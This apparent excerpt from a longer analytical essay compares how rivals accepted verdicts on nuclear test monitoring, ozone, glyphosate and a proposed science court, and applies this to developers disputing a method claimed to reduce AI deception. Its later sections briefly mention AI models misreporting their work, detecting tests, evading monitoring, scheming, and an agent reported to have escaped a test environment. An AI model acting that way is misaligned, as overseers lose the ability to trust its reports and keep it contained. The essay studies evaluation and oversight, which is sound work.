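In the 1950s, public alarm about radioactive fallout pushed the United States and the Soviet Union to discuss a ban on nuclear tests. Each expected the other to take advantage. The Americans wanted a monitoring system in place before signing anything, and the Soviets feared that foreign inspectors would be spies. In April 1958, President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused because he considered a test ban a political matter.

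The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada sat on one side, and scientists from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania on the other. The conference had no neutral members, so the rivals' own experts had to produce the verdict together.

In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the talks written for the CIA, agency official Scoville says the Soviets argued mostly from theory, which made detection look easy, while the Americans relied on measurements, which made it look hard. When the two sides disagreed about how far away a listening post could detect the pressure wave from an explosion in the air, three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 observations of real tests. The Soviets accepted the scientists' much shorter ranges. They also gave way on using aircraft to collect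 radioactive debris, although they were plainly worried about spying. Scoville may flatter his own side, but he also records its embarrassments, such as when an American cited a test to show that shielding could hide an explosion's radio signal, then had to admit that the bomb had been 75 feet underground.

Underground tests were the hardest problem because their seismic signals resemble those of earthquakes. The experts had data from only one, an American explosion called Rainier in September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons of TNT). The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, first announced that instruments had detected Rainier from no more than 400 km away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km, though the Alaskan recording it relied on contained many other signals of similar size.

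The experts agreed to tell explosions from earthquakes by the "first motion" of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. The experts wanted clear readings from at least five stations for each event.

This rule determined the size of the network. The West calculated that identifying one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 stations, while the Soviets had proposed about 100. The two sides then raised the target to five kilotons. The West now wanted 160 to 170 stations and the Soviets 130, and the Soviets accepted the Western figure shortly before the conference ended. The experts expected the network to identify 90% of events of that size. The rest, between 20 and 100 a year, might need an inspection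 on the ground, but the conference did not settle who could order one.

Eisenhower called the result especially important because it was "concurred in by the experts of the Soviet Union", and offered to negotiate a treaty based on the report.

### When one side brings new data

The agreement lasted about four months. In October 1958, the United States set off eight underground explosions in the Hardtack II test series, and two produced enough seismic data to check the Geneva conclusions. The signals were only about 60% as strong as the Rainier data had suggested, and the first motion was harder to read. American seismologists concluded that the experts' findings about five-kiloton explosions were more accurate for 20-kiloton explosions.

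American officials tried to present the new data fairly. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that they decided to show the data to the Soviet delegation before releasing it to the press, to publish the measurements without conclusions, and to propose a joint working group. James Fisk, who had led the American scientists at Geneva, told the meeting that the new data was more reliable than Rainier's but still very uncertain, and that further tests could move the estimates in either direction.

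The Soviets refused to consider the data because the instruments were not the ones specified at Geneva. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. This might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviets asked why a country that was serious about a ban would spend money on evading it. But the 1958 conference had barely discussed deliberate evasion, and its network was of limited use against a country trying to hide its tests.

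A joint working group finally examined the Hardtack data in late 1959. By then the Soviet scientists had stronger objections. They pointed out that fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two explosions were calibrated well enough to measure the size of the blasts, and that the Americans had averaged in readings from a zone roughly 1,000 to 2,000 km away, where seismic waves are naturally weak. The group could not agree on a joint statement, so the Soviet, British and American delegations each attached their own.

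The Soviet doubts were convenient, but they were also closer to the truth on the main point. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the real number at about zero.

Part of the error came from converting seismic magnitude into bomb yield. American experts apparently used the formula *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y*, where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. This formula, which came from explosions in Nevada, gives about 19 kilotons for a magnitude of 4.75. At the main Soviet test site, where the rock carries seismic waves better, the relation turned out to be *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, so the same magnitude means only 2.5 kilotons. The Americans had therefore overestimated what the Soviets could hide there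 by a factor of more than seven. An assessor could make a similar mistake if it calibrated a test for false reports using A's models and then applied it to B's.

The negotiators never agreed on inspections. Around the end of 1962, President Kennedy wanted eight to ten a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev offered two or three. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. By the late 1960s, several years too late for the treaty, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. They had found that first motion was an unreliable way to tell explosions from earthquakes, but that earthquakes produce waves along the earth's surface that are, on average, more than six times larger than those from an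 explosion with an equally strong signal through the earth's interior.

### A monitoring system without a judge

In 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left another expert meeting in Geneva convinced that occasional meetings would never produce results. Their idea led to a permanent Group of Scientific Experts, which the Geneva disarmament conference created in July 1976. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an account by one of the group's Italian members, lists participants from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries such as Sweden and India.

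The group had to specify a worldwide seismic network and a way of sharing its data. It did not have to accuse anyone of testing or decide whether a ban was wise. Even in 1984, when relations between the superpowers were very poor, the group adopted its third report unanimously, as its chairman told the Conference on Disarmament (1984).

The Group of Scientific Experts also tested the exchange of seismic data in three trials. In the first, a worldwide trial in 1984, participants exchanged short summaries of seismic signals. In the second, in 1991, they shared full recordings through data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The third began in 1995 and built a prototype of a single international centre. The trials mainly used natural earthquakes, which provided new data every day and could be located correctly without exposing any government's secrets or weakening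 its arguments.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted a similar design, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. The total of 170 matches the upper figure from 1958. The treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023), the organisation that runs the network, gives every member state "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to all the data. The international data centre can screen out events that look natural, but member states make the "final judgements" about what happened. Governments therefore agreed on shared measurements without appointing an arbiter. The treaty's rules for on-site inspections are stricter about neutrality than the 1958 conference was, because nobody from the accusing or the accused country may join the inspection team.

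A recent dispute involved events too small for the shared monitoring data to explain. On 6 February 2026, an American official accused China of having carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of using decoupling, which muffles the seismic signal, to conceal its testing. China called the accusation groundless. The same day, Floyd (2026) responded in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the organization's monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. Eleven days later, Floyd added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500 tons of TNT at which it can identify a nuclear test, so the data could not establish their cause. The first statement therefore did not clear China, though readers could easily take it that way.

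The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a small signal and said that it "cannot confirm or refute" the accusation (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The largest signal reduction measured from decoupling is a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and scientists expect 20 to 40 in hard rock like that of China's test site. This is far less than Latter's 300 but enough to hide a test of several hundred tons. The treaty's inspectors might have settled the matter, but they cannot be sent until the treaty enters into force. That requires nine more ratifications, including by the United States and China.

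The United States is still learning to recognise nuclear tests concealed by decoupling. In the autumn of 2026, it blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to mimic such a test, Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. Tests for deception in AI models also have to detect concealment.

### Ozone: why did DuPont change its mind?

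Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making them if they proved a threat to health, but for years it said the evidence was too weak.

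In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production by about half. The chief American negotiator later told the Senate that the treaty had imposed real costs because of dangers that rested on "scientific theories rather than on proven facts". Benedick (2005) considered this perhaps the treaty's most extraordinary feature.

DuPont was still resisting deeper cuts the following spring. On 4 March 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to American senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March, the Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings. NASA had organised the panel with other agencies, and more than 100 scientists took part, reportedly including DuPont's atmospheric scientist, Mack McFarland. They compared satellite readings with readings from ground instruments and found that some satellite data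 had exaggerated the ozone loss because an instrument had deteriorated. After correcting for this, they still found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had declined.

On 24 March, DuPont announced that it aimed to phase out the most damaging CFCs completely. It sold $600 million worth of them a year, about a quarter of the world's supply, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Later reviews supported the panel. Scientists meeting in the Netherlands confirmed its main result that October. An international assessment for UNEP (1989), the UN's environment programme, found that ozone in northern latitudes had fallen by 3 to 5% between 1969 and 1988. It also found strong evidence that chlorine and bromine chemicals were the main cause of the hole over Antarctica.

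DuPont appears to have accepted an expensive verdict within ten days, but it may have done so because it expected to make money from the replacements. According to Dialogue Earth, the company had identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Around the time of the Montreal Protocol, it applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives. In 1988, the head of its Freon division described "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". The substitutes would struggle to sell while cheap CFCs remained available, so DuPont had a reason to want a rule that made all its competitors stop making CFCs too.

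Profit explains why DuPont was willing to stop making CFCs, but it explains the timing less well. The company had known about its best substitute for twelve years, the Montreal Protocol was six months old, and DuPont's chairman was still defending CFCs on 4 March. The main known change over the next three weeks was in the evidence. The panel's findings were also awkward for DuPont to ignore because it had publicly promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if a stated condition was met.

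However, Heckert's letter may have been a bargaining position. Three weeks is quick for a decision about a $600 million business, so DuPont may have had a plan ready. The letter also promised less than the headlines suggested. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the ozone dispute, notes that production would end only as substitutes became available. DuPont could keep selling CFCs in the meantime.

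Developing countries, which had no substitutes to sell, objected to the new timetable when Europe and the United States agreed in March 1989 to cut CFCs faster. According to the same chronology, they cited the cost of substitutes and scientific uncertainty. They had access to much the same findings as DuPont but faced different costs. Maxwell (1997) observes that industries usually respond to such concerns by saying alternatives are lacking or too expensive, and DuPont could no longer say this convincingly. The panel probably determined when DuPont changed its position, and the substitutes made the change affordable, but it is doubtful that either would have been enough alone.

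The treaty also gave its members a regular way to revise their view. In 1989 they set up expert panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and kept the panels' work separate from political decisions, according to the United Nations. As evidence accumulated, governments extended the controls from eight chemicals to more than 90. A country that accepted one assessment knew that the next one could correct it.

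### Glyphosate: two bodies, two verdicts

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller that Monsanto introduced in the 1970s. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classed it as "probably carcinogenic". That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found it "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". In *Scientists take sides* (2016), Reuters compared the two verdicts and asked in the headline who was right.

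The usual explanation, that the two bodies answered different questions, is only partly right. A hazard is something that can cause harm at some dose, and a risk is the chance that it will do so at the doses people actually encounter. IARC classifies hazards, while EFSA also helps regulators decide about exposure. Specialists told Lincoln Daily News in 2015 that both bodies were probably right in their own contexts. However, this distinction doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because EFSA's conclusion used the word "hazard" too.

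Another difference is that IARC considered both glyphosate and the weedkillers that contain it, which include other chemicals, while EFSA assessed only glyphosate. If one of those other chemicals were harmful, IARC could be right about the weedkillers and EFSA could be right about glyphosate.

IARC and EFSA also had different rules about evidence. An IARC working group consists of outside scientists who prepare for about a year and then meet for eight days. *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate*, a defence of the IARC verdict, explains that they use only publicly available evidence. EFSA worked with experts from European governments and built on an assessment by a German federal institute. It could also use unpublished studies that the manufacturers had paid for and submitted.

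Suppose four of eight published animal studies find extra tumours, but only one of twelve unpublished studies does. A body that reads only the published studies would see extra tumours in half of them, while a body that reads all 20 would see them in a quarter. The two bodies could disagree even if both reported honestly. The second has more evidence, but outsiders cannot check the unpublished studies, and the companies that paid for them wanted a particular answer, as did the factories that hired their own auditors in Gujarat.

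The two bodies weighed even the overlapping evidence differently. IARC found limited evidence of cancer in humans and sufficient evidence in laboratory animals. EFSA called the human evidence very limited and did not find the animal evidence convincing. EFSA had considered IARC's work. The timeline in EFSA (2015) shows that the German assessors reviewed the IARC report in August and that EFSA held a second expert consultation on cancer in September.

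The argument then became personal. Christopher Portier, an American scientist who had advised the IARC group, led a letter from 96 scientists against EFSA's conclusion on glyphosate. Critics pointed out that he also worked part-time for an environmental campaign group. IARC replied that he had attended only as an invited specialist and had not drafted text or taken part in the evaluation. EFSA's director, Bernhard Url, called the letter "Facebook science". FoodIngredientsFirst's *EFSA defends conclusion to its assessment of glyphosate safety* reported that Url had also described IARC's work as a "first screening assessment", and that the two bodies would meet early in 2016 to compare evidence and methods. Genetic Literacy Project's *Glyphosate findings spark war of words between WHO, European agencies* (2016), an excerpt on a site that generally sides with the regulators, reported that IARC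 instead declined to meet and demanded that EFSA correct alleged errors.

In the public debate over glyphosate, each side cited the verdict that supported it. The Ecologist's *EFSA and EU member states vs. WHO on glyphosate as carcinogen* contrasted IARC's published science with EFSA's "secret industry studies". Bayer, which bought the glyphosate manufacturer Monsanto in 2018, sided with the regulators. Its *EPA and other regulators' assessments of IARC* quotes the EPA's list of national and international bodies that agree with the agency. Lawyers used IARC's classification to sue Monsanto on behalf of cancer patients, while the European Union renewed its approval of glyphosate in 2017 and 2023.

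Many of the regulators on the list reviewed the same company studies, so their number is weaker evidence than it looks. But IARC's independence from industry doesn't make its conclusion right either. For A and B, the more practical lesson is that two competent bodies can reach different verdicts and deepen a dispute if nobody fixes the question and the evidence beforehand. A panel limited to published papers could find little support for A's method while an auditor with access to A's files found that it worked, and each side would cite the finding that favored it.

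### The science court

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, proposed an institution to prevent this kind of stalemate. It would judge disputed scientific facts separately from the political decisions that depended on them. A government task force worked out the details in 1976, and newspapers called the proposed institution the "science court".

*Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* describes Kantrowitz's proposed procedure, which resembled a trial. The judges would be impartial scientists from fields close to the dispute but not involved in it. Experts for each side would state their case and cross-examine one another. The judges alone would then decide on and publish a report on the facts, which would have no legal force. For A and B, the judges might come from statistics or computer security, and B's engineers could question A's in public.

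The best-known attempt to use it was in Minnesota. Two electricity cooperatives were building a high-voltage line across western farmland, and many farmers objected. Some said it would damage their health. A state council held hearings and rejected the health claims, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. According to MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020), protesters blocked surveyors and damaged equipment, and gunshots injured a guard.

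In 1977, Minnesota Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court for a dispute over a power line that farmers opposed. The farmers did not reject the idea outright. A protest newsletter from that December, preserved in the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*, contained articles in favour of both a science court and a halt to construction. But the court never met. Perpich sent state troopers to protect construction in January 1978, and the line went ahead.

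One reason for the failure may be that health was not the main issue. Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed farmers and concluded that health and safety were not their main reasons for protesting, as Physics Today reported. The wider dispute was about land and whether the state needed the line, so a court could have found the line safe and left most of the farmers just as angry. Casper was not a neutral observer by then, as he had run for lieutenant governor in sympathy with the farmers, and supporters of the science court maintained that health and safety were the issues people raised most. Both accounts could be right, since people may raise health objections because officials are more likely to listen to them.

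Even a purely factual question can be impossible to answer as asked. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, imagines an opponent of apple juice who says that drinking five gallons a year harms the body. Judges would find this hard to disprove, because it is intrinsically difficult to show that an effect is absent. Suppose the juice raised the rate of some disease from 100 to 105 cases per 100,000 people. In a study of 100,000 drinkers and 100,000 abstainers, chance alone would often produce a gap of ten or fifteen cases, so the study could neither detect the harm nor rule it out.

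The judges would then have to decide how small an effect is too small to matter, and who gets the benefit of the doubt. These are value judgements, and a court that makes them without saying so is no longer ruling only on facts. The court's defenders reasonably answered that a finding that nobody knows would still help politicians, who could stop pretending otherwise and decide on that basis. Separating facts from values is also easier when the people with authority over values set the threshold first.

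A's claim that its method stops deception is also a claim of absence, so a court would have to judge a narrower one, such as "treated models misreport fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of this kind". Whether that rate is low enough depends on how the model will be used, and a hospital might choose a different limit from a games company. A and B could therefore ask their customers or a regulator to set the limit before the experts begin.

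### Five conditions for acceptance

The table compares the four cases and alignment claims like A's on features that seem to affect whether rivals accept a verdict.

| Condition | Nuclear tests | Ozone | Glyphosate | Minnesota power line | Alignment claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed measure | First motion in 1958, later replaced by better methods | Yes, the amount of ozone overhead | No, the bodies studied different things and weighed evidence differently | None that covered the farmers' wider objections | Possible for false reports, but none for deception |
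| Shared data | One underground test in 1958, and all network data under the 1996 treaty | Largely | Only in part | The court never met to examine any | Rare, because developers hold most of the evidence |
| Seats for the rivals' own experts | Yes, all of them in 1958 | Yes, reportedly, among many others | Manufacturers supplied studies but did not judge them | Planned as witnesses only | Seldom offered to a competitor |
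| Cost of accepting the verdict | Foreign inspectors and limits on weapons | Moderate for DuPont, higher for poorer countries | A major product for one side, a campaign for the other | The line for one side, farmland for the other | For B, three months and the computing |
| Chance to repeat the test | Earthquakes every day, explosions often | Continuous measurement | Years for each new study | Slow health studies | Easy to rerun a test, expensive to retrain a model |

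Four well-known cases cannot prove which condition matters most, especially since several conditions changed together. Comparisons within a single case are more informative because fewer other things differ.

The nuclear experts reached agreement in August 1958 but not in late 1959, though many of the same people and governments were involved. Both sides were represented each time, so representation alone was not enough. The new data in 1959 came from the US Hardtack tests on US territory, and accepting it would have meant more stations or more inspections in the Soviet Union. A and B could avoid relying on one side's data by producing the decisive data together. If A alone ran a further experiment after the verdict, B would probably dispute the result, as the Soviets disputed the Hardtack data.

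Cost seems to have mattered even when the data was good. DuPont and the developing countries could read the same ozone assessments, but DuPont, which had substitutes to sell, found them more persuasive. B is more like the developing countries, because it would be paying for a method that A owns. A could reduce B's resistance by licensing the method cheaply, or by agreeing to accept any other method that passed the same test, which might give B a product of its own to promote. The sums are small compared with the stakes in the nuclear talks, where governments thought their national survival was at risk, so a three-month delay need not be an insurmountable obstacle.

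The main weakness of alignment claims is the lack of an agreed measure. Ozone scientists could argue about a faulty satellite because they knew what it was supposed to measure and had other instruments to check it against. Researchers testing AI systems for deception have no second instrument that everyone trusts. In this respect the field is closer to seismology in 1958, when experts planned a worldwide system for detecting nuclear tests around first motion, the initial direction of ground movement, and later found that the method hardly worked. There is some reason for hope, since a large, well-funded research programme produced a better method within about a decade.

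The chance to repeat the test is the most promising of the five for A and B. An assessor can run thousands of tasks in a day, while a single animal cancer study takes about two years. But more runs help little if the models can detect that they are being tested.

The most useful precedent comes from the seismologists, who practised on earthquakes before anyone asked them to judge an explosion. A, B and other developers could practise on open-weight models that none of them sells, some with planted faults and some without. Each company's staff and an outside institute would test the same models and compare their answers. Because the companies' own products wouldn't be tested, they could find out where their methods disagreed and improve them at little commercial risk. The Group of Scientific Experts spent 20 years practising, and B has three months, so the work would have to start well before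 the dispute.

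## How rival developers respond to an outside verdict

Suppose an assessor runs a trial and announces that developer A's method passed. A rival, developer B, must then decide whether to believe the verdict and whether to retrain its own model, and it can believe the verdict without retraining.

### How far should a pass move B?

Before the verdict, B thinks the method works with some probability *p*. Let *t* be the probability that the assessor passes a method that works, and *f* its false pass rate. After a pass, Bayes' rule puts B's belief that the method works at:

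*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the method works and passes. The bottom adds the chance that it is useless and passes. If the method fails the test, the same formula applies with 1 − *t* in place of *t* and 1 − *f* in place of *f*.

Suppose *p* = 0.3 and B considers the assessor fair, with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1. Out of 1,000 methods like A's, 300 would work, and 270 of those would pass. Of the 700 useless ones, 70 would also pass. So 270 of the 340 passes would be correct, and a pass raises B's belief to 79%.

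B might instead think the assessor favours A, perhaps because it hopes for more of A's business. Such an assessor passes nearly everything that works (*t* = 0.98) but also most of what doesn't (*f* = 0.6).

| What B hears, starting from 30% | B's belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| A pass from the fair assessor | 79% |
| A fail from the fair assessor | 5% |
| A pass from the leaning assessor | 41% |
| A fail from the leaning assessor | 2% |
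| Passes from two fair assessors whose errors are independent | 97% |
| Passes from two fair assessors who make identical errors | 79% |

If assessors friendly to developer A approve its method, rival developer B learns little, but a rejection from them would nearly settle the dispute. As with the two AI panels, a second approval adds evidence only if the second group of assessors could have made different mistakes from the first.

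In this calculation, *t* and *f* are B's estimates of the assessor's pass rates. If the assessor's actual false pass rate is 10% but B thinks it is 60%, a correct pass will raise B's confidence only to about 41%. An assessor therefore has to make few mistakes and also show B how often it makes them.

### Believing the verdict without adopting the method

B should adopt the method if the probability that it works, as B judges it, multiplied by the loss a working method would avert, is greater than the cost of adopting it. Suppose retraining costs B $60 million, including the sales it loses during the delay, and a working method would save it $100 million in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. B should then adopt the method if it is more than 60% confident that the method works. B would be that confident after a pass from the fair assessor, but not after one from the leaning assessor.

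This makes B's distrust easier to examine. If B agrees that the assessor passes 90% of working methods, it can justify refusing after a pass only if it claims that the assessor also passes more than about 26% of useless ones. B would struggle to defend that figure if the assessor had just caught 19 of the 20 deceptive models that B's own engineers planted.

But if a working method would save B only $70 million, the threshold rises to 86%. After one fair pass, B would think the method probably works but still have good reason not to adopt it. A second independent pass would change that decision. If the method would save B only $50 million, no verdict could justify adopting it, because it would cost more than it saved even if it were certain to work.

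The loss in this rule is B's own, but when a model misreports its work, much of the harm may fall on customers and the public. If the total harm is $250 million and B pays for a fifth of it, B counts only $50 million and refuses to adopt, even though society as a whole would gain from adoption at any belief above 24%.

Real developers don't calculate so neatly, and they have sometimes accepted long delays. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from an isolated test environment. It did so "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people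 AI can get*. B could therefore conceivably accept a three-month delay. But both companies acted on their own judgement, and they may be less willing to act on an outside verdict.

### What happened to 1,120 findings

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for evidence that developers act on outside findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

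Most of these findings did not need a response. Casper and colleagues narrowed them to 211 that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the developer.

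A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and say explicitly that it was responding to the finding. A company would therefore appear to have done nothing if it fixed the problem privately, or if it announced the fix without mentioning the report that prompted it.

So the 86% doesn't measure how often companies ignored a finding. If they had quietly dealt with half of the 154 cases, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure. The researchers also could not count findings that never reached the public. In METR's four-company report, for example, a company could withdraw silently.

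Governments rarely forced companies to act on adverse findings. Casper and colleagues found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. After comparing AI assessors with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, they concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes could make companies respond more consistently.

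Most of these findings were about a fault in a company's own product, which is where the company has the clearest reason to act. Acting on a verdict in favour of A's method would be harder for B, because B would have to copy a competitor and change a product in which the assessor might have found no fault. B might be more willing if it expected the method to improve its product, but the record gives A little reason to assume that B will respond to a good report.

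Requiring developers to reply to a verdict would help even if they remained free not to act on it. An arbiter could ask each company to publish within 30 days what it will do about the verdict and why. A company that thought the test was unfair would have to say which part was unfair. If it believed the verdict but found the method too expensive, customers would learn that too.

### When competitors test each other

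In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models without an outside assessor. They published the results that August. The models are now old, but the exchange showed how direct competitors behave when they judge each other.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 against four of its own models, and neither company's models did better on every test. The Claude models generally did well when a user's requests conflicted with higher-priority instructions, but were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting tricks to bypass their safeguards. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and Sonnet 4 did best on scheming, which includes the kind of deceptive behaviour A claims to have reduced.

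Both sides had grounds to object to the methods. In one set of tests, people found prompts by attacking particular models, then replayed them on others. OpenAI had aimed these prompts at its own models, so it was not surprised that Claude did better. In one of the tests of safeguards, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for its automated grader's mistakes. A less scrupulous competitor could have left those mistakes in. OpenAI warned that fair, exact comparisons were difficult because it knew its own models better and had different access to them.

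The great advantage of having B run the test instead of an outsider is that B would trust the result. Other people would also learn from it, though more from a pass than from a fail. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 30% chance that the method works, and expects B's engineers to pass only 40% of working methods and 2% of useless ones, because B wants A to fail. A pass would raise the customer's estimate to 90%, while a fail would lower it only to 21%.

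There is less evidence that either company changed its plans because of the exchange. OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic had found generally matched its own research priorities, and that its newer model, GPT-5, had substantially reduced sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It did not credit that improvement to Anthropic's tests. A response like this would not count under Casper and colleagues' definition, even if the tests had some influence inside the company.

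Relations between the two companies were also poor at the time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that month because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. The safety results still came out, which is encouraging, but the episode shows why an arrangement between rival developers shouldn't depend on goodwill.

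OpenAI concluded that standard tools would make further exchanges easier, and that independent evaluators could be particularly useful in providing those tools. Developers have been more cautious about how much authority an outside assessor should have. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate" and that these may help build confidence in safety claims. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside tests as "additional evidence" for claims about capabilities and safeguards, and neither description commits a company to accept an assessor's findings.

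### The dispute over a shared yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a harder disagreement, about how to measure AI progress in order to limit it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also includes OpenAI's figures, which he published knowing they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

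To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each piece of text that actually came next. If there are *N* pieces and the probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the average loss is:

*L* = −(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity is *e* to the power of *L*, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely options each time.

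On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took the idea further in the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and perplexity would help to measure how close they were to it. The statement left out details that an arbiter would need. As Constantin points out, it did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it.

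Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. He praised loss as a research tool but objected to using it alone as the basis for a limit.

Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of a model's ability to write code and solve problems comes from a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on loss and on a general capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could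 therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their models' loss look worse. He expects a limit on pretraining to push them towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

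Outsiders have produced evidence on two of these points. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight models improve at about 52% of the usual pace (95% range 35–75%) when the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model stays the same. If that held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. This supports Kaplan's objection but also suggests that the limit would slow progress considerably.

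*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of how a company could cheat on a perplexity limit, by training a model never to use the letter Z. The model would then give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one, or disagree about whether a change in training counted as a trick.

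Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity as one measure among several, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think a third party could also fairly easily create a shared set of test passages. That would address a weakness in OpenAI's figures, which cover 13 models and show loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that the figures come from passages of OpenAI's own code. Competitors can't repeat the measurement without that code.

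A and B would face a similar problem with false reports. Perplexity has an exact mathematical definition, yet the two companies disagree about whether it tracks what they want to limit. The rate of false reports is also fairly easy to define, but B can object that it doesn't track deception. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest two properties for any definition that companies have to obey. It should still work when companies relabel their activities to escape it, and reasonable experts should largely agree on how to apply it. If A could reclassify a false report as an "incomplete summary", its rate of false reports would fall without any change in the model.

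This dispute progressed much faster than the older scientific disputes over nuclear tests and ozone. Within two weeks, each company had released data that developers rarely share, and they were arguing about specific figures that other people could check. Releasing the data was probably easier because neither company had to accept a limit first. A and B could likewise begin by publishing the same measurement of their existing models, before anyone proposes that B retrain.

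### Would American and Chinese developers accept the same body?

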